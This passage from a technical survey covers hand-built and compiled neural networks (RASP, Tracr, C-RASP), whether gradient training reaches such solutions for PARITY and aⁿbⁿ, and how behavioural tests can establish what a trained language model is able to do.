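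- The next layer converts this value into a very large number by averaging the tenth powers of the positions.
- The layer after that uses the large number to score all positions. Position k leads every other position by an amount that grows at least like n⁶, so softmax attention reads almost nothing else.

This works only if 1s make up a small fraction of the string, so an additional layer at the start distributes the bits among M interleaved copies of the string, with zeros in the gaps. Each copy also gets an extra 1 so that it contains at least one. The last layer combines the M parities, and the extra 1s cancel out because M is even.

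Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that PARITY needs at least two layers, but not that it needs four under their more realistic assumptions. They also choose α and the permitted fraction of 1s to be "small enough" without giving values, and they don't report running the network. Their network is closer to real transformers than Chiang and Cholak's, but nobody can run it until someone works out those constants.

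### RASP and Tracr

Writing out matrices is slow and invites mistakes. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, therefore designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, like the small networks inside a layer. The operation "select" states which positions each position attends to, and "aggregate" averages the values found there. A three-line program computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are x:

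```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input xacx, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it, and the third averages the selected values, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers at will. Every "aggregate" needs an attention head in a later layer than its inputs, so a program also shows how many layers and heads are enough. Reversing a string, for instance, takes two layers, one to find the length and one to fetch each symbol from the opposite end.

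A very short RASP program can compute PARITY by counting the 1s and taking the remainder after division by 2. Chiang and Cholak point out that this program does not prove that a transformer for PARITY exists. RASP's attention spreads evenly over the selected positions and ignores all others, which softmax can only approximate. RASP also allows "the remainder after division by 2" as a single elementwise step, although no small network of fixed size can compute it for every count. Weiss and colleagues left the translation of RASP programs into actual weights outside the scope of their work.

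*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a hand-written RASP program that translates English sentences into logical forms. The program matches flat patterns, such as a noun phrase, a verb like "gave" and two more noun phrases. It runs in a RASP interpreter and could in theory be compiled into network weights, so it is good evidence about the algorithm but is not yet an actual network.

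*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists every value that each variable can take. It then translates each elementwise operation into a small network and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head. Finally, it assigns these pieces to layers and assembles the weight matrices. To imitate RASP's all-or-nothing selection, it multiplies the attention scores by 100, which leaves unselected positions with almost no attention weight.

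Tracr's list of possible values is finite only because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance. With a finite list, the compiler can store an elementwise function as a lookup table and so avoid the problem with remainders. But a PARITY network built this way, like the 1986 design, is evidence only about strings up to the chosen length.

Each variable in the compiled network has dimensions that nothing else uses. The network that computes the fraction of x's has 14 numbers at each position: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for frac_prevs. A reader can follow the program's steps by printing these numbers.

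### Compiled networks as known answers

Researchers who try to explain a trained network usually have no correct explanation to check theirs against, but a compiled network's source code provides one. Lindner and colleagues proposed Tracr mainly to make this check possible, and others soon used it to evaluate an automatic method for finding the parts of a transformer that carry out a task.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) builds a harder test from compiled networks. Two RASP programs detect an a followed directly by a b. One applies a single joint rule to the pair, and the other checks separately whether the previous symbol is an a and whether the current one is a b. The compiled networks agree at all 98 positions of the 30 possible strings of one to four letters, so comparing outputs on these strings cannot tell them apart. The test is whether a method can distinguish the pair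 of internal directions the compiler used from every wrong pair of named directions and from 500 random pairs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also compiles RASP programs, to study when two explanations of a network are equivalent.

Success on compiled networks is weak evidence that a method will work on trained models, because compiled networks are unusually tidy. A method that only looks for variables in separate dimensions would do well on them but might fail on a trained model, where many variables share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests "a minimum bar". Failure is stronger evidence against a method, although the method could conceivably depend on some feature that only trained models have.

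*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that frontier language models, rather than people, wrote the weights of game-playing networks directly from a description of the game and its source code. One of these networks has only 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486. Its large weights make its units act as on/off switches, much like the saturated gates in the LSTM. Ordinary programs written by the same models still scored higher than the networks. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) also does without a compiler or an intermediate language.

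Other researchers build functions into existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists compilers that put a processor or a file system into versions of Qwen3.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. LM2 itself adds layers to a host model, and these layers exactly reproduce the calculations of a separately trained network. A model altered in this way computes the function, but it did not learn to do so in its own training, so a working language model may provide no evidence that the function is learnable.

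### What training may produce instead

Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs with the same architecture as their hand-built one, and the best of them first failed at n = 73. Even when training succeeds, the trained network may work differently from the hand-built one. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but the one-layer transformers they trained reached 99 per cent accuracy. These transformers spread their attention fairly evenly over the input, which suggests that they counted how often each symbol occurred and wrote the symbols out in order. This method works because the alphabet is small.

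Even light training can replace the mechanism of a network that starts out correct. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks by training a single matrix that squeezes the activations into fewer dimensions. They froze all other weights and penalised any departure from the original activations at each layer. The network that computes the fraction of x's shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without loss. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity of its layer outputs to the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each target position, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number, so its source code no longer described exactly how it worked.

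Some trained networks do contain short programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reverses the translation from program to network, and often recovers a readable, RASP-like program from a small transformer trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. This evidence applies to those particular models and came from examining their trained weights, which building a network by hand cannot replace.

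## Finding out whether training reaches such weights

To find out whether training reaches the weights of a hand-built network, or others that work as well, researchers can train networks with the same architecture and compare the results. They can also try to prove which functions gradient descent is likely to reach.

### Trained and hand-built networks for aⁿbⁿ

Lan and colleagues compared trained LSTMs with their hand-built one. They generated the training strings with a random process that adds another a and b with probability 0.7 and otherwise stops. They varied the number of training strings, from 500 to 10,000, and the method of drawing the starting weights. They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, in which a network fits chance features of its training examples. These were penalties on large weights, dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping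 (ending training once the error on separate validation strings stops falling). They ran each of the 672 settings with five random seeds, for a total of 3,360 runs.

The best run used 950 training strings, the longest of which had n = 21. The resulting network first failed at n = 73. On a test with every n from 1 to 1,500, its accuracy was 77.3 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the hand-built network.

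Both results are weaker than they look. The researchers picked the best run using validation strings from n = 22 to n = 71, so success up to n = 72 goes only one step beyond the lengths used in that choice. The accuracy figure is the share of single predictions that are correct, from the first b to the end of the string. A network that always predicts another b, and never the end, gets every string wrong but still scores 99.87 per cent. The trained network scored lower than that, even though it handles the first 72 strings correctly.

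The trained network learned to count, but inexactly. On the string with n = 73, the cell that does most of the counting never reaches 73 and drops slightly below 0 before the b's run out. The network then predicts the end one symbol too early, so it accepts 73 a's followed by 72 b's.

### Why the correct network is not an optimum

Training minimises an objective, so it may miss the correct network because the search gets stuck before it reaches the minimum, or because the minimum is at a different network. Lan and colleagues examined the second possibility with four objectives. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. L1 adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the cross-entropy, and L2 adds λ times the sum of their squares. The fourth objective, minimum description length, adds the number of bits needed to write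 the weights down.

The table gives the lowest loss the researchers found in the neighbourhood of each network, and the test accuracy at that lowest point.

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Accuracy there | Near the best trained network | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 100% | 0.358 | 77.33% |
| With L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 100% | 16.7 | 77.21% |
| With L1, λ = 1 | 2,480 | 0% | 163 | 0.13% |
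| With L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 99.87% | 42.3 | 77.21% |
| With L2, λ = 1 | 372,000 | 99.87% | 420 | 70.38% |
| Description length | 3,920 | 100% | 5,880 | 77.98% |

The two networks have nearly the same cross-entropy, and the best network trained without early stopping or penalties reached 0.357, which is lower than the hand-built network's. A network gets the lowest cross-entropy by reproducing the frequencies in the training sample, including those that differ by chance from the true probabilities. Suppose 300 of the 950 strings were empty, when the expected number is 285. A network that gives an immediate end a probability of 0.316 would have a lower loss than one that gives the correct 0.3. An error that begins at n = 73 adds almost nothing to the loss, even with unlimited data, because the random process produces a string with n ≥ 73 only about five times in a trillion.

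L1 and L2 penalise the large weights that keep the hand-built network's gates open. Replacing a constant term of 127 with 5 makes its L2 penalty 645 times smaller. The gate then opens to 0.993 instead of 1, so it keeps 87 per cent of a count after 21 steps but only 61 per cent after 73. In the L2 rows, accuracy near the hand-built network is 99.87 per cent, exactly the score of a network that never predicts the end. This suggests that the lowest point nearby is such a network.

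The hand-built network also uses larger weights than it needs. If 20 replaced 127 throughout the LSTM cell, the gates would still round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the L2 penalty on those weights at λ = 0.1 would fall from about 40,000 to 1,000. The lower penalty is still more than 20 times the loss near the trained network, so the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of 127.

The hand-built network has the lower loss when the loss is description length. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and give longer codes to larger numerators and denominators. The weight 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.993, or 993/1000, takes about 43. Simple weights therefore have short codes even when they are large. But the number of bits changes in jumps as a weight varies, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. In 2022, Lan and others used an evolutionary search to minimise description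 length, and it produced networks that are correct for every n.

Lan and colleagues warn that they searched only parts of the loss surface. Around each network, they computed the loss at 2,601 points on a plane spanned by two random directions in a space of about a hundred dimensions. One lower point nearby shows that the hand-built network is not an optimum, but the researchers concede that L1 or L2 might have a better optimum elsewhere with perfect performance. They also cannot rule out that a worse network has a shorter description.

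They nevertheless conclude that the failures are inherent in how people currently train networks. The experiment covers one language, one network size and one learning rate, so it supports this conclusion for the procedure they used, but the conclusion remains a hypothesis for other training procedures.

### Sensitivity

Recurrent networks easily learn PARITY and generalise to longer strings, but transformers don't. Theorists have linked this difference to sensitivity, which also limits what a one-layer transformer can compute. On a single string x, the sensitivity of a function f is

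s(x, f) = the number of positions i for which f(x with bit i flipped) ≠ f(x).

Take the string 110. Flipping any of its bits changes the number of 1s from even to odd, so the sensitivity of PARITY is 3. MAJORITY answers "yes" on 110. Flipping either 1 turns this into a "no", but flipping the 0 gives 111, which is still a "yes", so the sensitivity of MAJORITY is 2. The eight strings of three bits give the following values, with FIRST (is the first bit a 1?) for comparison:

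| Number of 1s | Number of strings | PARITY | MAJORITY | FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* proves that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function on long strings stops computing it correctly if its weights change slightly. In PARITY, for example, flipping any one of the N input bits changes the answer, but each bit has an influence of only about 1/N. The network has to magnify that influence, either with large weights or through layer normalisation. If the weights stay fixed as N grows, layer normalisation has to magnify it more, which also magnifies small errors in the weights.

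The theorem measures this fragility by adding a random vector Δ of length ρ to the weights. For a network that answers +1 or −1 and is wide enough for its depth (more than 12 dimensions per layer), it states that

average of (f_{θ+Δ}(x) − f_θ(x))² ≥ (average sensitivity)/N − r

in the limit of long strings and then of small ρ. The term r shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For PARITY, the average sensitivity divided by N is 1, so the squared change is at least close to 1, which is what one would get if the output collapsed from ±1 to an undecided 0. For MAJORITY, the fraction falls towards zero (at N = 10,000 it is about 0.008), so the theorem predicts no such damage. The order of the limits matters: however small the change in the weights, it ruins PARITY once the strings are long enough.

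The loss around correct weights for PARITY therefore rises more steeply as the strings get longer, and a training step that is slightly too large moves the weights away from the solution. Hahn and Rofin measured this steepness in trained transformers and found that it increased with string length for PARITY but not for MAJORITY. The steepness disappears when the network is allowed to write intermediate results. The theorem describes only the loss near a solution, not the path that training takes, so it makes the failure of training plausible but does not prove it.

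### How much of the weight space computes a function

Kövér and colleagues looked at the number of strings on which a function has sensitivity 0, which they write as K₀(N). They proved, for layer normalisation with ε = 0 and a fixed margin, that a transformer with L layers, D dimensions and randomly drawn weights almost surely has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings at every sufficiently large N. If a function has fewer, the weights that compute it at all large lengths have zero volume in the weight space. For two layers and 64 dimensions, the exponent is 10.75. The bound exceeds a single string only if D > 10L + 1. Large language models easily meet this condition, but some of the networks in the researchers' own experiments don't, since these had as few as 16 dimensions.

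PARITY has no strings of sensitivity 0, so it falls below the bound. MAJORITY has many, because flipping a single bit changes the output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal. At N = 100, about 84 per cent of strings have sensitivity 0 under MAJORITY, so the theorem does not settle the case of MAJORITY.

FIRST, the task of repeating the first bit, also has no strings of sensitivity 0, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The theorem therefore excludes FIRST on the same grounds as PARITY. In the experiments, however, every transformer trained on FIRST at length 100 learned it perfectly, while training on PARITY at the same length failed. The theorem's criterion cannot explain this difference because it treats the two functions alike.

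FIRST fails on long inputs because attention becomes diluted. If a head gives the first position a score 10 points higher than every other position, it puts 96 per cent of its attention there when N = 1,000, but only 2 per cent when N = 1,000,000. Layer normalisation can magnify the remaining signal, but it does so at every length only for exceptional weights. As with ε > 0, the failures may therefore begin only beyond practical lengths.

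Zero volume also doesn't by itself imply that training fails. Among all lines y = wx, the line with w = 2 has zero volume, yet gradient descent finds it from noiseless examples of y = 2x. Kövér and colleagues connect volume to training by citing work on randomly drawn networks that fit their training data, but they grant that gradient descent is not the same as random drawing. At any single string length, the volume is zero only if no weights exceed the margin on every string of that length, because a small enough change to weights that do exceed it leaves the answers the same.

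### C-RASP and length generalisation

A more successful predictor of length generalisation is whether a short counting program can solve the task. C-RASP is a version of RASP for such programs. At each position, a program can check the current symbol, count the earlier and current positions that meet a condition, compare sums of counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". This program recognises aⁿbⁿ, where # means "the number of positions so far with":

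bad = the symbol is a, and #b ≥ 1

accept = #bad = 0, and #a = #b

On abab, the second a comes after a b, so #bad is 1 and the program rejects the string. A transformer can do this kind of counting by averaging over all positions so far. C-RASP has no operation for the remainder after division by 2, and no C-RASP program recognises PARITY for strings of every length.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner generalises to all lengths on the languages that C-RASP can define. The idealised learner is not gradient descent, so experiments are needed to test whether real training behaves the same way. Yang, Veseli and colleagues ran the broadest such experiment in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026). They devised an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can define a given regular language, meaning one that a machine with a fixed number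 of states can recognise. They then trained small GPT-2 models on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, to predict the machine's state after each symbol. On strings of up to 500 symbols, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for the languages in C-RASP and collapsed soon after length 50 for the others.

The theory also separates two languages that look almost the same. The first consists of blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the second of blocks ab and aabb. C-RASP can define only the first, and the trained models generalised only on the first. In the second language, the beginnings abaab and aabba both contain three a's and two b's, but only aabba may continue with another a. Both also have two a's that open a block and one that comes second in a block, so counting those doesn't help either. In the first language, a similar count does determine what may follow.

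The experiment's failures are stronger evidence than its successes, because the researchers selected the best results. For each language, they chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random seeds until five runs were perfect on short strings, and plotted the best of the five. Even with this selection, the networks failed to generalise on languages outside C-RASP. For languages inside it, the plotted curves show only that at least one run generalised, whereas learnability requires reliable success. The researchers also removed positional encodings and put a separator after each symbol, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

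### How long the training strings have to be

Even an ideal learner needs training strings long enough to rule out wrong programs. Let f(c) be the smallest length such that any two different languages with programs of size at most c differ on some string of that length or shorter. A learner that sees every string up to length f(c), correctly labelled, can identify any language with a program of size at most c by checking all such programs.

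In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute an upper limit on f(c) for C-RASP programs with two or more levels of nested counting. They showed how to turn any polynomial equation into a program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve the equation. If a limit on f(c) were computable, one could test every string up to that length to find out whether the program accepts any, and so whether the equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

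The result concerns the worst case over all programs of a given size, so particular tasks may still need only short strings. For a restricted form of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, the same researchers found a computable limit on the string length needed. This limit grows exponentially with program size, and they proved that some programs need strings this long.

The amount of training data needed may explain an apparent counterexample. C-RASP can define the language of strings with an even number of a's and at most 50 a's in total by listing the permitted counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), yet transformers fail to generalise on it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that its upper limit on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with the permitted number of a's. For the task of checking whether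 a string contains more than k a's, the limit grows only as a power of k, and transformers generalise much better. The explanation fits these experiments but is not established, because a high upper limit does not prove that training needs that many strings.

### Proofs that training succeeds

Some theorems do cover gradient descent, for narrow classes of targets. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of an unknown selection of bits in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate parities. In 2023, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett studied linear regression with a single attention layer without softmax, which receives example pairs and a new x and has to predict the matching y. They proved that training with infinitely small steps, from suitable random starting weights, brings the layer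 to the best possible weights for this task. Both proofs rely on a very simple architecture, and the first also relies on intermediate results that training data rarely contain.

A bound on the number of examples is not yet a proof that gradient descent works. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, proved a bound for transformers that learn C-RASP programs by guess and check, which means drawing random weights until they fit all the training data. If the program fixes M of the network's weights and each weight can take Q values, the learner reaches an error below t with probability 1 − δ after

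(M log Q + 3 log(2/δ))/t

examples. For M = 1,000, Q = 16, an error of 1 per cent and δ = 0.05, this is about 280,000 examples. But the chance of drawing the right values for those 1,000 weights is 1 in 16^1000, or about 1 in 10^1204. The theorem limits the data and not the time, so it doesn't show that any practical method finds the program.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a construction. Suppose the prompt contains m pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow a linear rule. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, predicts the following for a new x after one step of size η:

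prediction = (η/m) · [y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_m(x_m·x)]

An attention layer without softmax computes exactly this sum if the scores are x_i·x and the values are (η/m)y_i. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.4 and x = 3, the sum and the layer's output are both 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the correct answer for y = 2x.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks of this kind on regression tasks, and the networks' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. This supports the claim for those networks beyond the construction itself. Language models, unlike these networks, use softmax and learn from ordinary text, so for them the construction shows only that a related architecture could work this way.

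Later tests on pretrained models did not confirm the explanation. In 2023, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The two processes responded differently to the order of the examples and shifted the model's output probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis. In 2024, Deutch and colleagues re-examined measurements that others had taken as evidence that the two processes are similar. Untrained models scored about as high on them as trained ones, even though untrained models cannot learn in context, so the measurements could not support the claim of similarity. A modified form of gradient descent, which follows the order in which information passes through the layers, matched in-context learning better, so some looser relation may still hold.

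### A procedure for testing learnability

The following steps can show whether training reaches a hand-built network's weights, or other weights that compute the same function.

1. Run the same training procedure with many random seeds, and report all the attempts along with the successes. If none of five runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 20 failures out of 20, it could still be 14 per cent.

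2. Vary the number of training strings and their maximum length, for instance 20, 40 and 80. If the first failure always comes shortly after the longest training string, the network has probably learned a rule that works only in that range.

3. Choose the best run on one set of lengths and test it on strings well beyond them, since the choice itself favours networks that do well on the lengths used to make it.

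4. Compute the loss of the hand-built weights on the same training data. If it is lower than the loss of the trained network, the search has missed a better solution, and more runs or a different optimiser may help. If it is higher, the objective favours a different network, so a better search is unlikely to help. If the two are almost equal, as with cross-entropy for aⁿbⁿ, the training data barely distinguish the networks.

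5. Start training from the hand-built weights and see whether the network remains correct. Gates that are fully open need special care here. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient through a gate with a constant term of 127 is exactly zero, so those weights stay put even if better ones exist. Smaller constants, such as 5, let them move.

6. Report the first length at which the network fails, next to the longest training length and the lengths used for selection. For the best LSTM of Lan and colleagues, these are 73, 21 and 22 to 71. The test should include strings just outside the language, such as 73 a's followed by 72 b's, because a network can predict most symbols correctly and still accept them.

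## Testing what a trained model does

Researchers can test a trained model by giving it inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. These behavioural tests don't require access to the weights, so they often provide the only evidence that outsiders can collect about a commercial language model. But a model may give right answers without using the rule in question, and it may give wrong answers even though the same weights would follow the rule under better conditions.

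### A definition of capability

In 2024, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a definition of what it means for a model to be able to do something. They first separate the parts of a test. A query is one instance of the task, such as the pair (23, 34) for addition, and a success condition determines which outputs count as correct. The model is only the function f_θ. The background conditions are everything else that affects the answer, including the wording of the prompt, the tokeniser that cuts text into the units the model reads, and the method of choosing each output symbol from the model's probabilities.

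In the "naive protocol" for testing whether a model has an ability, a tester gives the model one query under one set of background conditions. The tester concludes that the model has the ability if the answer is right and lacks it if the answer is wrong.

A single right answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every symbol of its output at random, whatever the input. It has some chance of answering any question correctly, but it would be odd to say it can do arithmetic. A definition of capability therefore has to require reliability, meaning success across many queries.

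A wrong answer can also mislead, because competence differs from performance. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail to do so in a badly lit room, but the expertise does not vanish when somebody dims the lights. Similarly, a language model has the same weights whether the prompt is clear or confusing. According to Harding and Sharadin, most people in machine learning work with the following definition, which they call the orthodox analysis:

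a model is able to do a task if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across queries.

They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. Somebody who has memorised the labels of all the vases in a test gets every one right without being able to spot a new forgery. In their language model example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has only repeated the number it was given.

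Requiring reliability seems to exclude this case, since the model would get other sums wrong, but the orthodox analysis would still credit addition to a model that only copies numbers. The background conditions include the procedure that turns queries into prompts, and a tester could use one that works out each sum and puts the result in the prompt. Any model that can copy a number would then answer every query correctly.

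Harding and Sharadin therefore make the definition conditional:

a model is able to do a task if there are background conditions under which, reliably across queries, its output is correct whenever doing the task is the best explanation of that output.

For short, they say that the model "tries" to do the task in such cases, without claiming that it has intentions. Their behavioural test for trying is that the output must change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. The model told to output 57 fails this test, because replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference to its answer. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 also fails, even if it happens to output 57, because its answer may change when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+".

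To evaluate a model, the tester discards all outputs that fail the test for trying and calculates the success rate on the rest. If that rate is high under some set of background conditions, the model has the ability.

### Problems with the test for trying

The behavioural test should require the output to change only when the correct answer changes. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes the query, but the answer is still 57. Taken literally, the test would reject a model that adds correctly, because its output stays the same.

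A model that multiplies would also pass the test and count as trying to add, because its output changes with the numbers but not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin's definition avoids this mistake because multiplication explains the outputs better than addition does. They advise testers to look for inputs on which two explanations predict different answers, but testers can only do this for explanations that somebody has thought of.

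Discarding outputs creates a more serious problem. Suppose a model computes PARITY correctly on strings of up to 10 bits and answers "odd" to every longer string. Flipping a bit in a longer string doesn't change the output, so the tester discards these outputs as non-attempts. The remaining answers are all correct, so the model seems to compute PARITY at every length. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when the model attempts fewer queries, so a tester has to report how many outputs they discarded and for which kinds of input.

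Harding and Sharadin discuss an extreme case in which safety training is so thorough that no prompt gets a model to attempt hate speech. One might still think the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. They suggest also requiring that the model have a real probability of producing the relevant outputs.

They also grant that outputs alone cannot distinguish two processes that produce the same output for every input. The conditional definition still improves on a single accuracy score, because testers who use it must count wrong answers separately from outputs that were not attempts at the task.

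### What a perfect score proves

If a model's true error rate is p, it answers n independent tests without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without an error, the bound is 0.3 per cent.

This bound holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. A model that always answers "no" when tested on the language aⁿbⁿ has a 38 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 random ten-letter strings of a's and b's. A better test takes half its strings from the language and half from near misses such as aaaaaabbbb.

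The tests also have to be independent. If a thousand questions come from ten templates, the model may get all the questions from a template right or all of them wrong, so the effective number of tests is closer to ten. Questions that appeared in the training data don't test for a general rule, because the model may have memorised the answers.

Even a very low error rate matters in long tasks. If each step has an independent 0.3 per cent chance of going wrong, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds only about 5 per cent of the time. A model could therefore pass 1,000 single-step tests without an error and still fail the whole task almost every time.

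### Kripke's "quus"

However many right answers a model gives, infinitely many rules fit them. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke considers a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. All of this person's past answers fit both addition and quus, a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 instead of 125 for 68 and 57. Asking the person to add 68 and 57 can rule out quus, but not a similar rule that differs from addition only above a million.

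Kripke asks whether any fact determines which rule a person follows. For a neural network, part of this problem disappears if we claim only that the network computes addition on a finite domain D. The weights and the number format determine the output for every input in D, so there is a definite fact about whether the network computes addition there.

How to describe a network that fails outside some range remains an open question. The hand-built counter for aⁿbⁿ stops at 256 in bfloat16. We could describe it as a counter that breaks down at 256 or as a device that counts perfectly up to 256. The builder's intention supports the first description, and a longer number format raises the limit, which also supports it. With a trained network, we can't appeal to a builder's intention, because nobody specified a rule for the weights.

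In practice, testers only need to rule out alternative rules that training might plausibly have produced, such as a memorised table or a shortcut that works on most of the training data.

### Tests that separate competing rules

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature the rule depends on. Linguists use such pairs to test whether a language model has a rule of grammar. For example, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Topic and length cannot explain a preference for "are", because they are the same in both versions. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is", because "cabinet" is singular.

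But a model that matches the verb to the first noun would also choose "are". To exclude this rule, the tester needs another example whose verb agrees with the second noun, such as "The author that the guards admire". For PARITY, two strings that differ in a single bit form a minimal pair. Testers can use such pairs to find which bit a model ignores, which they can't learn from its overall accuracy.

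Testers can also build a test set on which a suspected shortcut fails. A well-known example is HANS, published by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen in 2019, which tests natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies another). The researchers suspected that BERT, a language model from Google, often answered "yes" just because the first sentence contained the words of the second. "The pilot thanked the nurse" contains every word of "The nurse thanked the pilot" but does not imply it. BERT did well on the standard test, but in HANS examples like this one, it usually said that the first sentence implied the second.

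This failure came from the particular weights, since adding similar examples to the training data largely fixed it. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT for the same task 100 times. Accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, but accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Models with almost the same standard score can therefore follow different rules. Passing a test like HANS rules out only the shortcuts the test targets, and a model may rely on others.

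### Inputs that lead to the same state

Researchers can derive some tests from the rule itself rather than from a suspicion about shortcuts. When a string of the form aⁿbⁿ is read from left to right, aab and aaabb lead to the same state because each is missing exactly one b. A model that tracks this state must allow the same continuations after both. But aab and aaab lead to different states, even though the next symbol after each is b. The difference appears only one symbol later, so a test that checks only the next symbol can miss it.

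In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two kinds of score for tasks with finitely many states. The compression score measures how often a model allows the same continuations after two beginnings that lead to the same state. The distinction scores measure how well it finds the continuations that separate two different states.

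"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a simplified version of Connect-4 to show why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

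The main experiment used routes through Manhattan. The researchers turned taxi rides into lists of directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One model learned from the shortest routes between two points, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered, and a third from random walks. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next direction with another legal one.

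| Training routes | Legal next direction | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The percentages for legal directions are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path in 97 per cent of cases. But when two different routes led to the same intersection, with the same final destination, the model usually allowed different continuations after each.

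Even a model with a perfect map would get low distinction scores if it gave only shortest routes, because it would assign a low probability to streets that are legal but lead to a longer route, and the score counts these as errors. This could explain the low distinction scores, but not the compression scores of the model trained on shortest routes, because the shortest way onward from an intersection is the same however one reached it. It also doesn't explain why the models gave invalid directions after a detour.

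The compression score is also strict. A continuation counts as allowed if every direction in it has a probability above 1 per cent, so a pair fails if a direction has a probability of 1.1 per cent after one beginning and 0.9 per cent after the other. The model trained on random walks failed the compression test on half the states, but it still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its directions were random detours. These failures therefore had little practical effect until detours became even more frequent.

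Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by this model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions. They then took correct routes, added random errors at the model's own error rate, and reconstructed a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so the model was not simply following the correct map with occasional random errors.

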